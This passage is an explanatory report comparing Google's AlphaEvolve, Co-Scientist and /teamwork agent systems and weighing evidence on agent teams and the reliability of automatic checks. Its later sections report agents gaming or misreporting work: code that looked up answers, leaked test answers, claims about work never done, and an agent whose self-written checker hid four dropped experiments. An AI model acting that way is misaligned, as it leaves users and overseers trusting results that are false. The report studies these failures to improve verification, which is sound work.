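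/teamwork suits a task better than AlphaEvolve when partial progress is hard to score. Programs are easy to rank by how many vans they need, but a proof with 99 of its 100 steps complete may be worthless if the last step contains the whole difficulty. /teamwork relies on the orchestrator's plan, rather than a score, to decide what to do next, and the final check can be a simple pass or fail.

The Weil conjectures are an example of such a project. They concern the number of solutions to certain equations, and Pierre Deligne completed their proof in 1974. /teamwork with Gemini 4 Argon translated the proof into about 1.8 million lines of Lean without human help, according to WATTBA's *Google laat AI-agentteams een wiskundig vermoeden uit 2013 helpen bewijzen* (2026), a Dutch news article. The mathematics was already known, so the achievement was organizing a very large body of work in which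 later parts depend on earlier ones. AlphaEvolve's method suits this work poorly because most of it does not involve improving a program that already runs.

Some software projects contain tasks of both kinds, and /teamwork did both when it translated the video decoder libgav1 into Rust. The translation involved many modules that depend on one another, which suits /teamwork. Once the agents had a correct but slow version, the remaining task of speeding it up looked much more like one for AlphaEvolve, with a working program to start from, a number to improve (its speed) and a strict test of correctness (identical pixels).

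#### Where /teamwork resembles Co-Scientist

Long Proof, the /teamwork pattern for mathematics, begins much as Co-Scientist does, except that it merges competing strategies in small groups instead of rating them in a tournament. The big difference is that Co-Scientist then gives its best ideas to a scientist, while Long Proof continues until it has a complete proof.

The final check in /teamwork is not always automatic either. WATTBA reports that human experts approved six of the seven proofs that Google announced in August, and that Lean checked only the seventh. People made the final judgment on those six, as they do with Co-Scientist. However, they were judging complete arguments, which an expert can check by reading, while a hypothesis about a drug needs an experiment.

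### An illustration: one problem for all three systems

For example, the three systems would take different approaches to the claim that eight smaller copies of any convex body can cover it. The runs described here are imaginary, and the actual proof came from an experimental Google harness.

#### AlphaEvolve would need a score

AlphaEvolve could start with a single body, such as a unit cube. A program would choose positions for eight copies, and the evaluator would calculate λ, the smallest scale at which copies in those positions cover the original cube. A lower λ is better, and any value below 1 supports the claim.

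Aiger and colleagues cover the cube with eight copies at a scale of ⅔. AlphaEvolve could reduce this to ½, at which the copies fill the cube exactly. No arrangement can do better, because eight copies at a smaller scale have less total volume than the cube.

A flawed evaluator could still report a better score. Suppose it checks only 1,000 points in a regular grid, with 10 along each edge of the cube, including the corners. Eight smaller cubes with edges of length 4/9 can contain all these points, with five along each of their edges, and still have gaps between the cubes. The score would be 4/9, which is impossible for a real covering because the smaller cubes would fill only about 70% of the large one.

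Testing bodies one by one could not prove the claim, even with a perfect evaluator, because there are infinitely many bodies. AlphaEvolve might produce a program that finds eight positions for each of 1,000 test bodies, with a λ of at most 0.95. This would be encouraging, but an untested body could still be an exception.

Solids with flat faces can approximate a curved body ever more closely, but proving that smaller copies of each solid can cover it does not prove the same for the curved body. The scales of the copies might be 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, approaching 1, and a copy at scale 1 is no smaller than the original. Aiger and colleagues avoid this problem by using the flat-faced solids only to find a short outline on the curved body itself.

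AlphaEvolve could still help a mathematician look for a proof. The actual proof depends on showing that every body except a cube, or a slanted or stretched cube, has an outline shorter than 12 in suitable units. AlphaEvolve could search for a counterexample, and if it found none, the mathematician would have more reason to try to prove the claim. The mathematician Terence Tao describes a similar use in Google DeepMind's May overview, saying that quickly testing possible inequalities for counterexamples improves mathematicians' intuition and makes rigorous proofs easier to find.

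#### Co-Scientist would return ideas

A mathematician could ask Co-Scientist for promising ways to prove the claim. One agent might suggest extending a 1984 proof that covers centrally symmetric bodies, which look the same when every point moves to the opposite side of the center. Another might suggest treating the problem as one about light and looking for a short outline.

The agents would compare these ideas and look up related papers. The first might well rank higher because it starts from a case that someone has already proved, but the second led to the actual proof. A ranked list would be most useful if the agents kept both ideas and explained what they still had to establish for each.

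The mathematician would then have to write the proof, which takes the place of the laboratory experiment. Google has tested Co-Scientist mainly in the life sciences, so it is unclear how good its mathematical suggestions would be.

#### /teamwork would aim for a checked proof

With /teamwork, the mathematician would ask for a complete proof and could require, among other conditions, that it pass Lean's checks. The agents might consider the same two ideas, but they would have to work one out in full and return to the other if the first failed.

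The formal statement would need as much care as AlphaEvolve's evaluator. It must require λ < 1, because if it allowed λ = 1, Lean would accept a trivial proof in which the body covers itself.

A successful run would settle the claim for every convex body. An unsuccessful one might leave useful lemmas, but it would not show the claim is false. It could also produce less than an AlphaEvolve run that used little compute, which would at least return good coverings for particular bodies.

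### Does Google use the systems together?

Google connects some of these systems, but it does not appear to have described a project that used all three.

The closest link is between AlphaEvolve and Antigravity. Google offers a skill, or set of instructions, that lets a coding agent run AlphaEvolve. According to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, the agent sets up the experiment, monitors it and puts the best result back into the user's code. A /teamwork agent could in principle use this skill to speed up one slow routine in a large program, but press accounts of the November results do not mention any agent doing so.

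Google has also combined AlphaEvolve with a similar system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). ERA writes scientific software and searches through thousands of versions of the code for the one with the best score. The two systems are the basis of Computational Discovery, a tool for testing many scientific models in parallel (Matias, 2026, *A New Era of Discovery*).

Computational Discovery belongs to the same collection of tools as Hypothesis Generation, the public version of Co-Scientist. Kohli and Matias present them in *Gemini for Science* as tools for different steps of research. An epidemiologist might use Hypothesis Generation to find possible reasons flu spreads faster in some cities, then use Computational Discovery to see which model best predicts the recorded cases. The collection also includes Science Skills, which give agents in Antigravity access to more than 30 life science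 databases and tools.

In these examples, the user still chooses which system to use for each step. This takes some expertise, because they have to recognize when a vague idea has become precise enough to score or prove.

### Has anyone tested them on the same tasks?

No published test appears to compare the three systems directly. Their headline results can't substitute for such a test, because Google used different models for different problems. For instance, AlphaEvolve's 2025 results came from much older versions of Gemini than /teamwork's November results did, so the newer model could explain a large part of any difference.

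*CodeEvolve* (2025) shows how hard a fair comparison is even between systems of the same kind. CodeEvolve, an open-source alternative to AlphaEvolve that also evolves programs, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But its developers did not run AlphaEvolve themselves, so the two systems may have used very different amounts of computation. When they ran two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, with matching settings and budgets, CodeEvolve did better than both on six of nine problems.

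A similar test could compare AlphaEvolve and /teamwork on code for Google's TPU chips, which both systems have worked on. Each could start from the same slow program, with the same Gemini model, evaluator and budget. Co-Scientist would need a different test, since it does not produce finished code. Mathematicians could compare its proof strategies with those from the first stage of Long Proof, without knowing which system wrote which.

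## When does a team of agents do better than one?

A team may beat a single agent simply because it makes more attempts, or because its members divide the work or learn from one another. To find out which of these helps, researchers have to test each one separately and give the team and the single agent the same computing budget.

### How much do extra attempts help?

Suppose an agent solves a certain problem 5% of the time. Thirty independent agents all fail with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so at least one of them succeeds about 79% of the time. In general, if one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

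1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

The true chance is usually lower, because agents built on the same model repeat the same mistakes. Suppose 5% is an average across many problems. Each agent has a 10% chance of solving any problem in one half, and no chance in the other half because the model always misses the same idea. Thirty attempts at each problem would then solve about 96% of the first half and none of the second, or 48% overall.

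The gains shrink as the number of agents grows. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that on 12 long tasks, 50 independent agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 agents did.

A reviewer also has to recognize the right answer. If 5% of the answers are right, and the reviewer accepts all of those and 10% of the wrong ones, about two-thirds of the accepted answers will be wrong.

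Thirty attempts also cost about 30 times as much as one. *PACE* (2026) points out that comparing a team with a single attempt mixes the benefit of communication with the benefit of trying more often. In its invented example, a team raises accuracy from 60% to 70% but uses 7.2 times as many tokens.

Some published results don't separate the benefit of coordination from the benefit of repeated attempts. In *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026), an orchestrator chooses whether to start a new solution, combine existing ones or accept an answer. Across three models, accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, was between 4.7 and 18.0 percentage points higher than with a single call to each model. The gain may have come from repetition rather than from the orchestrator's choices.

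### Small teams that share what they find

Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving each side 100 agents. In one arrangement all 100 worked alone, and in another they formed ten separate teams of ten, with the members of each team able to post their successes and failures on a shared forum. No agent had a fixed role or a manager. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, for 12 hours on most tasks. An automatic scorer picked the best result.

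The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The table shows five of them, each with its own scale.

| Task | Best of 100 agents working alone | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in missing proofs in a Lean project | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Locate a source of groundwater pollution | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Classify the nodes of a graph | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Place advertisements on a grid | 77.3 | 77.8 |
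| Write a fast decoding kernel for a language model | 2.36 | 2.16 |

The Lean score is the percentage of missing proofs the agents completed. An average agent working alone scored 3.5%, and an average team scored 23.2%. On the decoding kernel, almost every attempt failed, so the agents had little to share.

#### Why ten small teams beat one big one

Wang and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* attempts is

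μ + *a*σ,

where *a* depends only on *N*. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. Ten teams therefore give up about one standard deviation by making fewer attempts. They come out ahead if working together raises the mean by more than that.

On the graph task, an agent working alone averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team averaged 79.0, which is 2.3 standard deviations higher. The formula predicts about 82 points for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams, close to the measured 81.5 and 95.1. The formula predicted the correct winner on nine of the 12 tasks.

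Ten teams of ten agents did 8% to 30% better than a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them. A single team makes only one attempt, so there are no other results to choose from. They ran the teams of 100 only once or twice per task, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Large teams also tend to settle on one approach. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. This copying spreads a good idea quickly but leaves fewer agents looking for a better one.

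The Lean result is limited evidence that teams do better, for two reasons. Both setups had the same number of agents and hours, but agents in teams used up to 2.2 times as many tokens as agents working alone. And with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, independent agents led on the same task by about one point.

#### Sharing messages while proving theorems

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much communication contributes to theorem proving. Their agents wrote complete Lean proofs for algebra problems. An agent could publish a short message about a finished piece of work, such as a lemma, and cite earlier messages it had used. Other agents could search the messages, and messages with more citations ranked higher.

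They compared three versions of a group of four agents, all running on the small model Qwen3.5-9B.

| What each agent could read | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Everyone's messages | 42% |
| Only its own earlier messages | 38% |
| No stored messages | 36% |

Keeping notes accounts for two percentage points of the gain, and reading the other agents' messages accounts for four. Larger groups did better. One agent solved 24% of the problems and 16 agents solved 56%, but 128 agents solved slightly less than 60%.

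### Is it better to give one agent the whole budget?

An alternative to a team of five agents is one agent that can work five times as long. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and teammates shared a folder of findings.

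On one game, five communicating agents cleared every level in 15% of trials. Five independent agents did so in about 8%, and a single agent with five times the usual number of moves never did. On another game, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, while the team of five succeeded 65% of the time.

Across all 25 games, it took 33 independent agents to match the team's success rate, and they used 4.9 times as many tokens. In the two games above, however, five agents did worse than one when the budget was so small that they had to share one agent's usual number of moves. Independent agents also did better than teams until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens.

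Agents can help each other by sharing ideas. In one puzzle, they had to write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent had the idea of placing each piece where it touches the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow to benefit from this. A second agent read its message and wrote a faster version. A third extended the rule to also count contact with the sides of the rectangle. Their final program filled 94.5% of the area on average, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 agents working alone.

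#### Where teams gain nothing

In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with three roles did no better than one agent that made the same number of model calls. Even with two to three times the computation, the team only matched the single agent's score of 0.739.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The comparison used three families of models and gave each team the same number of thinking tokens as the single agent. The single agents did as well or better, except when they had trouble using all the information in their context.

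Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In the games and the packing puzzle, agents could tell whether a teammate's idea had improved the result. Agents can rarely check this partway through a linked question, and one agent can often hold all the relevant facts in its context. If the question is divided, a fact may get lost when one agent hands its work to another. Park and colleagues also found that a team of two did no better than independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the feedback may not reliably show which partial solution is better.

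### Successive steps and the /boost command

KIberblick reports that in Google's past runs, building and revising tightly coupled code in successive steps worked better than having agents work on it in parallel. It gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unclear, as is whether both methods used the same amount of computation.

Simple arithmetic shows why the result is plausible. Suppose a program needs ten changes, and any two have a 10% chance of conflicting if different agents make them at the same time. Ten changes form 45 pairs, so there will be 4.5 conflicts on average, and an agent or a person has to find and repair them. A single agent that makes the changes one after another can take every earlier change into account. It needs more time, but it may need less computation in total.

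Google built /boost on this finding. The command runs a loop in which agents solve part of a problem, check the result and revise it. Google recommends it for four kinds of work:

- bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations
- difficult algorithms
- reorganizing code
- tracing a fault to its root cause.

All four can require understanding how several parts of a program interact.

/boost still uses several agents, so it may not suit a user who wants only one agent working at a time. In September, Google's documentation divided a /boost run into planning, "parallel execution & verification", and combining the results.

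Successive steps also differ from letting an agent continue. At least on the graph task, starting again helped much more than continuing. Wang and colleagues found that agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after 12, while the better of two independent six-hour attempts averaged 57.6 for the same 12 agent-hours.

### Does an orchestrator help?

/teamwork relies on an orchestrator, but in the closest controlled test, teams did worse with a manager. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an agent that assigned work and collected reports. On three tasks, managed teams did worse than both forum teams and independent agents at every budget. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average forum team scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for instructions and could learn of each other's findings only from the manager.

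The experiment gives reason to doubt that an orchestrator always helps, but it is weak evidence against /teamwork. Every agent could have attempted the whole task, so there was no need to divide it. Translating an operating-system kernel is different because somebody has to decide which modules to translate first and keep the parts compatible. /teamwork also keeps its plans and results in project files, which should make agents less dependent on the orchestrator's messages.

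Qi and colleagues also found that central coordination is vulnerable to missing agents. When each agent was missing from a random fifth of the steps, the score of a system with one coordinator fell by more than half. Google's handoff files and replacement orchestrators address this risk, but the company has not published a test of how well they work.

### What do teams of agents cost?

Google published no costs for its November projects, but other projects give a rough idea of what such work can cost.

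| Project | Size | Reported or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' runs with 100 agents | Up to 12 hours per agent | About $1,800 on most tasks |
| Lean version of a 500-page textbook | About 3,300 agents that finished their work | About $100,000 |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 agents and 130 billion output tokens | Several million to about $10 million at customer prices |

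*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) describes the textbook project, in which agents formalized all 340 target theorems and definitions in about a week, at roughly $300 each. The cost per successful agent was about $30, compared with $18 in Wang and colleagues' tests and about $10 for the operating system that Google's agents wrote in May.

Formalizing the textbook took about 130,000 lines of Lean. At the same cost per line, the 1.8 million lines that /teamwork wrote for the Weil conjectures would have cost about $1.4 million. The real figure could be very different, because Google used a newer model and some proofs are much harder to formalize than others.

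*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports the figures for OpenAI's proof about equations of fluid flow. The cost is an outside estimate of what a customer would pay. The same estimate puts OpenAI's own computing cost near $1 million. Some major results take less computation. Anthropic's August result on the Riemann zeta function involved about 60 subagents and 31 million tokens of mathematics.

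These prices don't include the time people spend checking the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave teams of agents research assignments ranging from a narrow topic to a whole field. Within weeks, the agents had produced so much that the researchers estimated they would need months to review it all.

Money may also be better spent on a stronger model than on a bigger team. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen teams against five agents running on OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same total price. The Qwen teams won on four of the eight tasks and lost on the other four.

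### Which approach suits which task?

| Kind of task | Approach the evidence favors |
|---|---|
| Hard search with a reliable score, and enough budget for each agent to explore | Several small teams that share their findings |
| The same kind of search on a small budget | One agent or a few independent attempts |
| Question that one agent can answer from the facts in its context | One agent |
| Tightly coupled code | Successive steps of building, checking and revising |
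| Large project with parts that agents can build separately | One team that divides the work |

The evidence is weakest for the last two rows. The recommendation for tightly coupled code rests on Google's unpublished analysis. For large projects, the textbook formalization shows that a team can finish the work, but there was no comparison with a single agent on the same budget. Park and colleagues cite earlier research that found teams clearly helped when the work divided cleanly.

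Many real projects, such as the libgav1 translation, contain several of these kinds of task. For a hard proof, a user with 30 agents might do better with three separate teams of ten than with one team of 30, especially if Lean can check the results.

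## How far can the automatic checks be trusted?

Automatic checks can provide anything from a proof that a theorem holds in every case to a language model's report that it found no fault in the work. A /teamwork project can use any of the checks in this table, listed roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | How a wrong result can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | The formal statement follows from Lean's rules | The formal statement differs from the intended theorem |
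| Exact comparison of outputs | The new program matches the old one on every input tried | The programs differ on an input that nobody tried |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected answers in the tests | The error is in behavior that no test covers |
| Simulator | The result works in a simplified version of the world | The simulator leaves out something important |
| Another model's review | The reviewer found no serious fault | The reviewer makes the same mistake as the author |

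The order depends on how thorough each check is. A test suite that programmers have extended for ten years may catch more errors than an exact comparison on three videos.

### How errors get through

Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 500 equals 0. Someone who wants to say that *a* and *b* differ by at most 10 might write (*a* − *b*)² ≤ 100, which is correct in ordinary arithmetic. But with Lean's natural numbers, *a* = 3 and *b* = 500 also satisfy this inequality. A theorem whose conclusion is this inequality would be much weaker than it looked, and Lean would still accept the proof.

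With an exact comparison, the risk of missing a fault depends on how many inputs the agents try. If a new decoder gets one video in 1,000 wrong, a comparison on 1,000 random videos has a 37% chance of missing the fault (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 5,000 videos, the chance falls below 1%. But these figures apply only to videos like those in the sample, and an attacker would look for an unusual file that makes the decoder fail.

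Searching for the best design in a simulator can also favor designs that benefit from what the simulator leaves out. For example, if a bridge simulator leaves out wind, some bridges that pass its checks could collapse in a storm. A search for the lightest bridge would tend to find those bridges, because resisting wind takes extra material. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes the similar point that AlphaEvolve's best-scoring materials are only leads until someone has made and measured them.

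### Why a larger search needs a stricter check

More attempts make a team more likely to find a right answer, but also more likely to accept a wrong one. If a check passes 2% of wrong answers, the chance that at least one of 30 independent wrong answers passes is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

| Share of wrong candidates that the check passes | Chance of a false acceptance with 30 | Chance with 100 |
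|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 5% |

A check that passes 2% of wrong candidates may be good enough for a single attempt at an everyday task. But if 100 agents attempt a problem that none of them can solve, the same check will probably accept at least one wrong candidate. To keep that risk at 5%, the check would have to pass only about one wrong candidate in 2,000.

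Candidates from the same model are not fully independent. If all 100 agents make the same mistake, a test suite will pass either all of their answers or none, so the risk of accepting a wrong answer stays close to 2%. A language model is a less consistent checker and may approve a proof it rejected earlier, so even a single wrong proof gets another chance to pass each time it is checked.

Feedback can also make a check less reliable. When agents revise rejected work, they fix only the errors that the check found. After many rounds, a wrong candidate may contain only errors that the check cannot detect.

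A second check helps most if it misses different errors from the first. If two independent checks each pass 2% of wrong candidates, only 0.04% will pass both, and the chance that at least one of 100 wrong candidates gets through falls to about 4%. But if the second check misses half of the errors the first missed, that chance is still 63%. Adding a Lean proof or a specialist's review is therefore likely to help more than another reviewer that runs on the same model.

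### When language models judge an open problem

In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) studied what can go wrong when a proof has no formal check. They recorded every model call in three runs of a proof-writing system, which together took 186 hours and cost $5,694. The system worked on the open problem of what share of the transmitted bits an adversary can erase before a message becomes unrecoverable. The answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3.

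The system accepted a proof only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it. Twelve proofs reached this stage and none passed. In ten of those cases, Claude's review ended in an error or came back in a form the software could not read, and the software recorded this as a rejection. Even a correct proof would have failed in these cases, and nothing alerted the researchers to the problem.

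The reviewers also disagreed. Gemini approved three proofs that GPT rejected, and in one review it called a proof "mathematically rigorous, complete". No expert has judged those three proofs, but a system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times. Gemini had written ten of the 12 proofs, so at least one of the three it approved was its own.

This matters for /teamwork because Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the base model for Colosseum's work on open problems. But 12 proofs on one problem are too few to estimate how often Gemini approves wrong proofs, and the newer Gemini 4 models may be better reviewers.

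#### How a correction became a "result"

The third failure was in the system's shared library of lemmas. The software collected useful statements from reviews as well as from proofs, and 24 of the 93 lemmas it added came from criticisms of rejected proofs. In one review, a model pointed out that a calculation gives 4/9 rather than 5/8. The software stored this correction as an established result, without the faulty argument it referred to.

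About 12% of the answers the agents received from the library cited at least one such lemma. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this harmed later proofs.

Google's Long Proof pattern has a partial defense, because its notes record why an argument failed. Lin and colleagues count a crashed experiment as missing evidence. The same rule should apply to reviewers, so a missing review counts as neither an approval nor a rejection.

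### Agents check better when they can use the code

A much larger experiment suggests that agents can be good checkers if they can examine more than a paper's text. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work for 12 weeks. Most of the studies were about small language models, so other agents could test the claims by running code. People chose the topics and set the budgets, but the agents were meant to do all the programming and writing.

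One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews at less than four cents each. Its referees, who read only the text, found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though these disclosed the limitation. The objections therefore gave an editor little help in telling faulty drafts from corrected ones.

An editor turned 276 of the criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data to find out which ones mattered. Of the 156 that referees had called major, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. An editor who relied on these labels would have made many mistakes in both directions.

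Reading the code was also an effective check. When the referees were unavailable, the journal's agent editor inspected the programs behind three papers and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, a different agent found leaked answers in its own study and withdrew it. Without the leaked answers, the study's reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

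The Auditor in Google's preview also looked for cheating by reading the code. The editor's success shows this can work, but three papers are too few to estimate how often such an inspection misses something.

The agents were much worse at deciding what a result meant. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. That is a basic mistake, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. In one case, agents presented thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as evidence that an AI system's ability to improve itself had collapsed.

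### Why none of 135 research papers passed

Agents often write some of their own checks, and these can repeat an error in the work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found this in an experiment with 15 open research questions. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied the questions and the requirements for a good answer. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every question, 135 in total.

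OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times against the scientists' conditions. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a further study of these papers, the grader had to cite evidence for each verdict and could mark a condition as undetermined. The undetermined option prevents a missing judgment from being confused with a rejection.

None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the test of research integrity. The most common problems were:

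- a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers)
- numbers that contradicted the agent's own records (85 papers)
- claims about work that the agent had not done (68 papers).

The standard was very strict. A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 papers lacked some of the required files or records. If the pass mark had been 90% of the scientific conditions, GPT-6 Astra would have passed that part of the test on four of its 15 papers. But 83 papers also missed the scientists' research targets, so missing files don't explain all the failures.

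Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned 45 experiments but left four out of the schedule. It then wrote a program that used the same schedule to check whether the work was complete, so the program reported that all 41 experiments had finished.

/teamwork should be less vulnerable to this mistake, because its checking agents can use the user-approved task description instead of a Worker's own list. The experiment did not test /teamwork or any Gemini model, so it can't show how well this works in practice.

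Google is also working on the problem outside /teamwork. In July, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) presented a prototype that builds a chain of evidence for the claims in an AI-written paper, along with an automatic audit of such papers.

### Who is responsible for the whole result?

A team can miss a serious problem even when each agent does its own part well. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. They compared a single agent with a team in which one agent managed eight others, each writing one part of the program.

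The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between staying within the cost limit and catching enough sepsis cases.

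Teams usually caught fewer cases than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1.

Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the complete program on patient data, and when they discovered that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. The gap was only four points among runs that were alike in whether anyone tested the program, found the problem and tried to fix it.

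This is good evidence for the explanation but does not prove it, because other differences between the runs could have affected both the agents' behavior and the result. Another limitation is that the language model that labeled the behavior had access to the outcome of each run.

#### A safety lead helped more than reviewers

The researchers then tried several changes to the team. Assigning reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions emphasized safety. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety worked better. That programmer could change any file, including those written by the other programmers.

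| Change to the team | Average increase in the share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 percentage points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety requirements | 15 percentage points |
| Safety lead | 26 percentage points |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 32 percentage points |

Combining a lead with written requirements was also the most reliable change in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams did worse than single agents on this task too, by 3 to 17 points, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference.

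#### How /teamwork's auditors compare

In a /teamwork run, the Success Auditor has to test the whole result. In the sepsis experiment, teams often skipped this step.

However, the auditors seem to have less power than the safety lead. The lead could repair a problem anywhere in the program, while an auditor in /teamwork apparently reports it and relies on the Orchestrator to assign a Worker to fix it. Workers may also be less likely to notice harm to other parts because each agent gets only the files for its own part.

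An auditor also needs to know what counts as a failure. In the sepsis task, a strict auditor would reject every program, because none can meet both goals. The team should then ask the user which goal matters more. If the team relaxed one goal without telling the user, its final program could look successful but miss many sick patients.

These findings may not carry over to /teamwork. All the agents in the experiment ran on Claude models, and the gap varied greatly even among those. In addition, most of Google's reported projects had goals that did not conflict, such as translating a program without changing its output.

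### What people still have to check

Google has some protection against most of these weaknesses, but each leaves work for a person.

| Weakness | Google's safeguard | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is wrong | Experts work with the agents | Read the statement, its definitions and any added assumptions |
| The tests leave gaps | Challengers look for counterexamples | Try unusual inputs, especially where failure would be dangerous |
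| Agents copy answers or fake the work | Auditors and stricter verification modes | Find out which mode the team used and what material it could reach |
| Reviewers share a blind spot | Separate roles, and sometimes a second model | Ask a specialist, or use a different kind of check |
| A reviewer returns no verdict | A record of the checks in the project files | Look for missing verdicts as well as rejections |
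| The parts work but the whole causes harm | A final test from end to end | Decide what would count as harm before the run starts |

Users can also test a check by giving it work they know is wrong. If a test suite catches all of 50 planted errors, that shows with 95% confidence only that it misses less than 6% of similar ones. Showing that it misses at most 0.05% would take about 6,000. Planting that many is realistic for software, where a program can insert the errors automatically, but not for proofs that specialists have to read.

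Specialists' time is already a limit in mathematics. Thang Luong, who led work on Google DeepMind's proof-writing agent Aletheia, told the company that he expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Lean can save specialists some of this work, because those who trust its check of a proof can concentrate on the statement and definitions. If only language models have reviewed a long proof, a specialist has to read all of it, since one false claim anywhere can invalidate the result.
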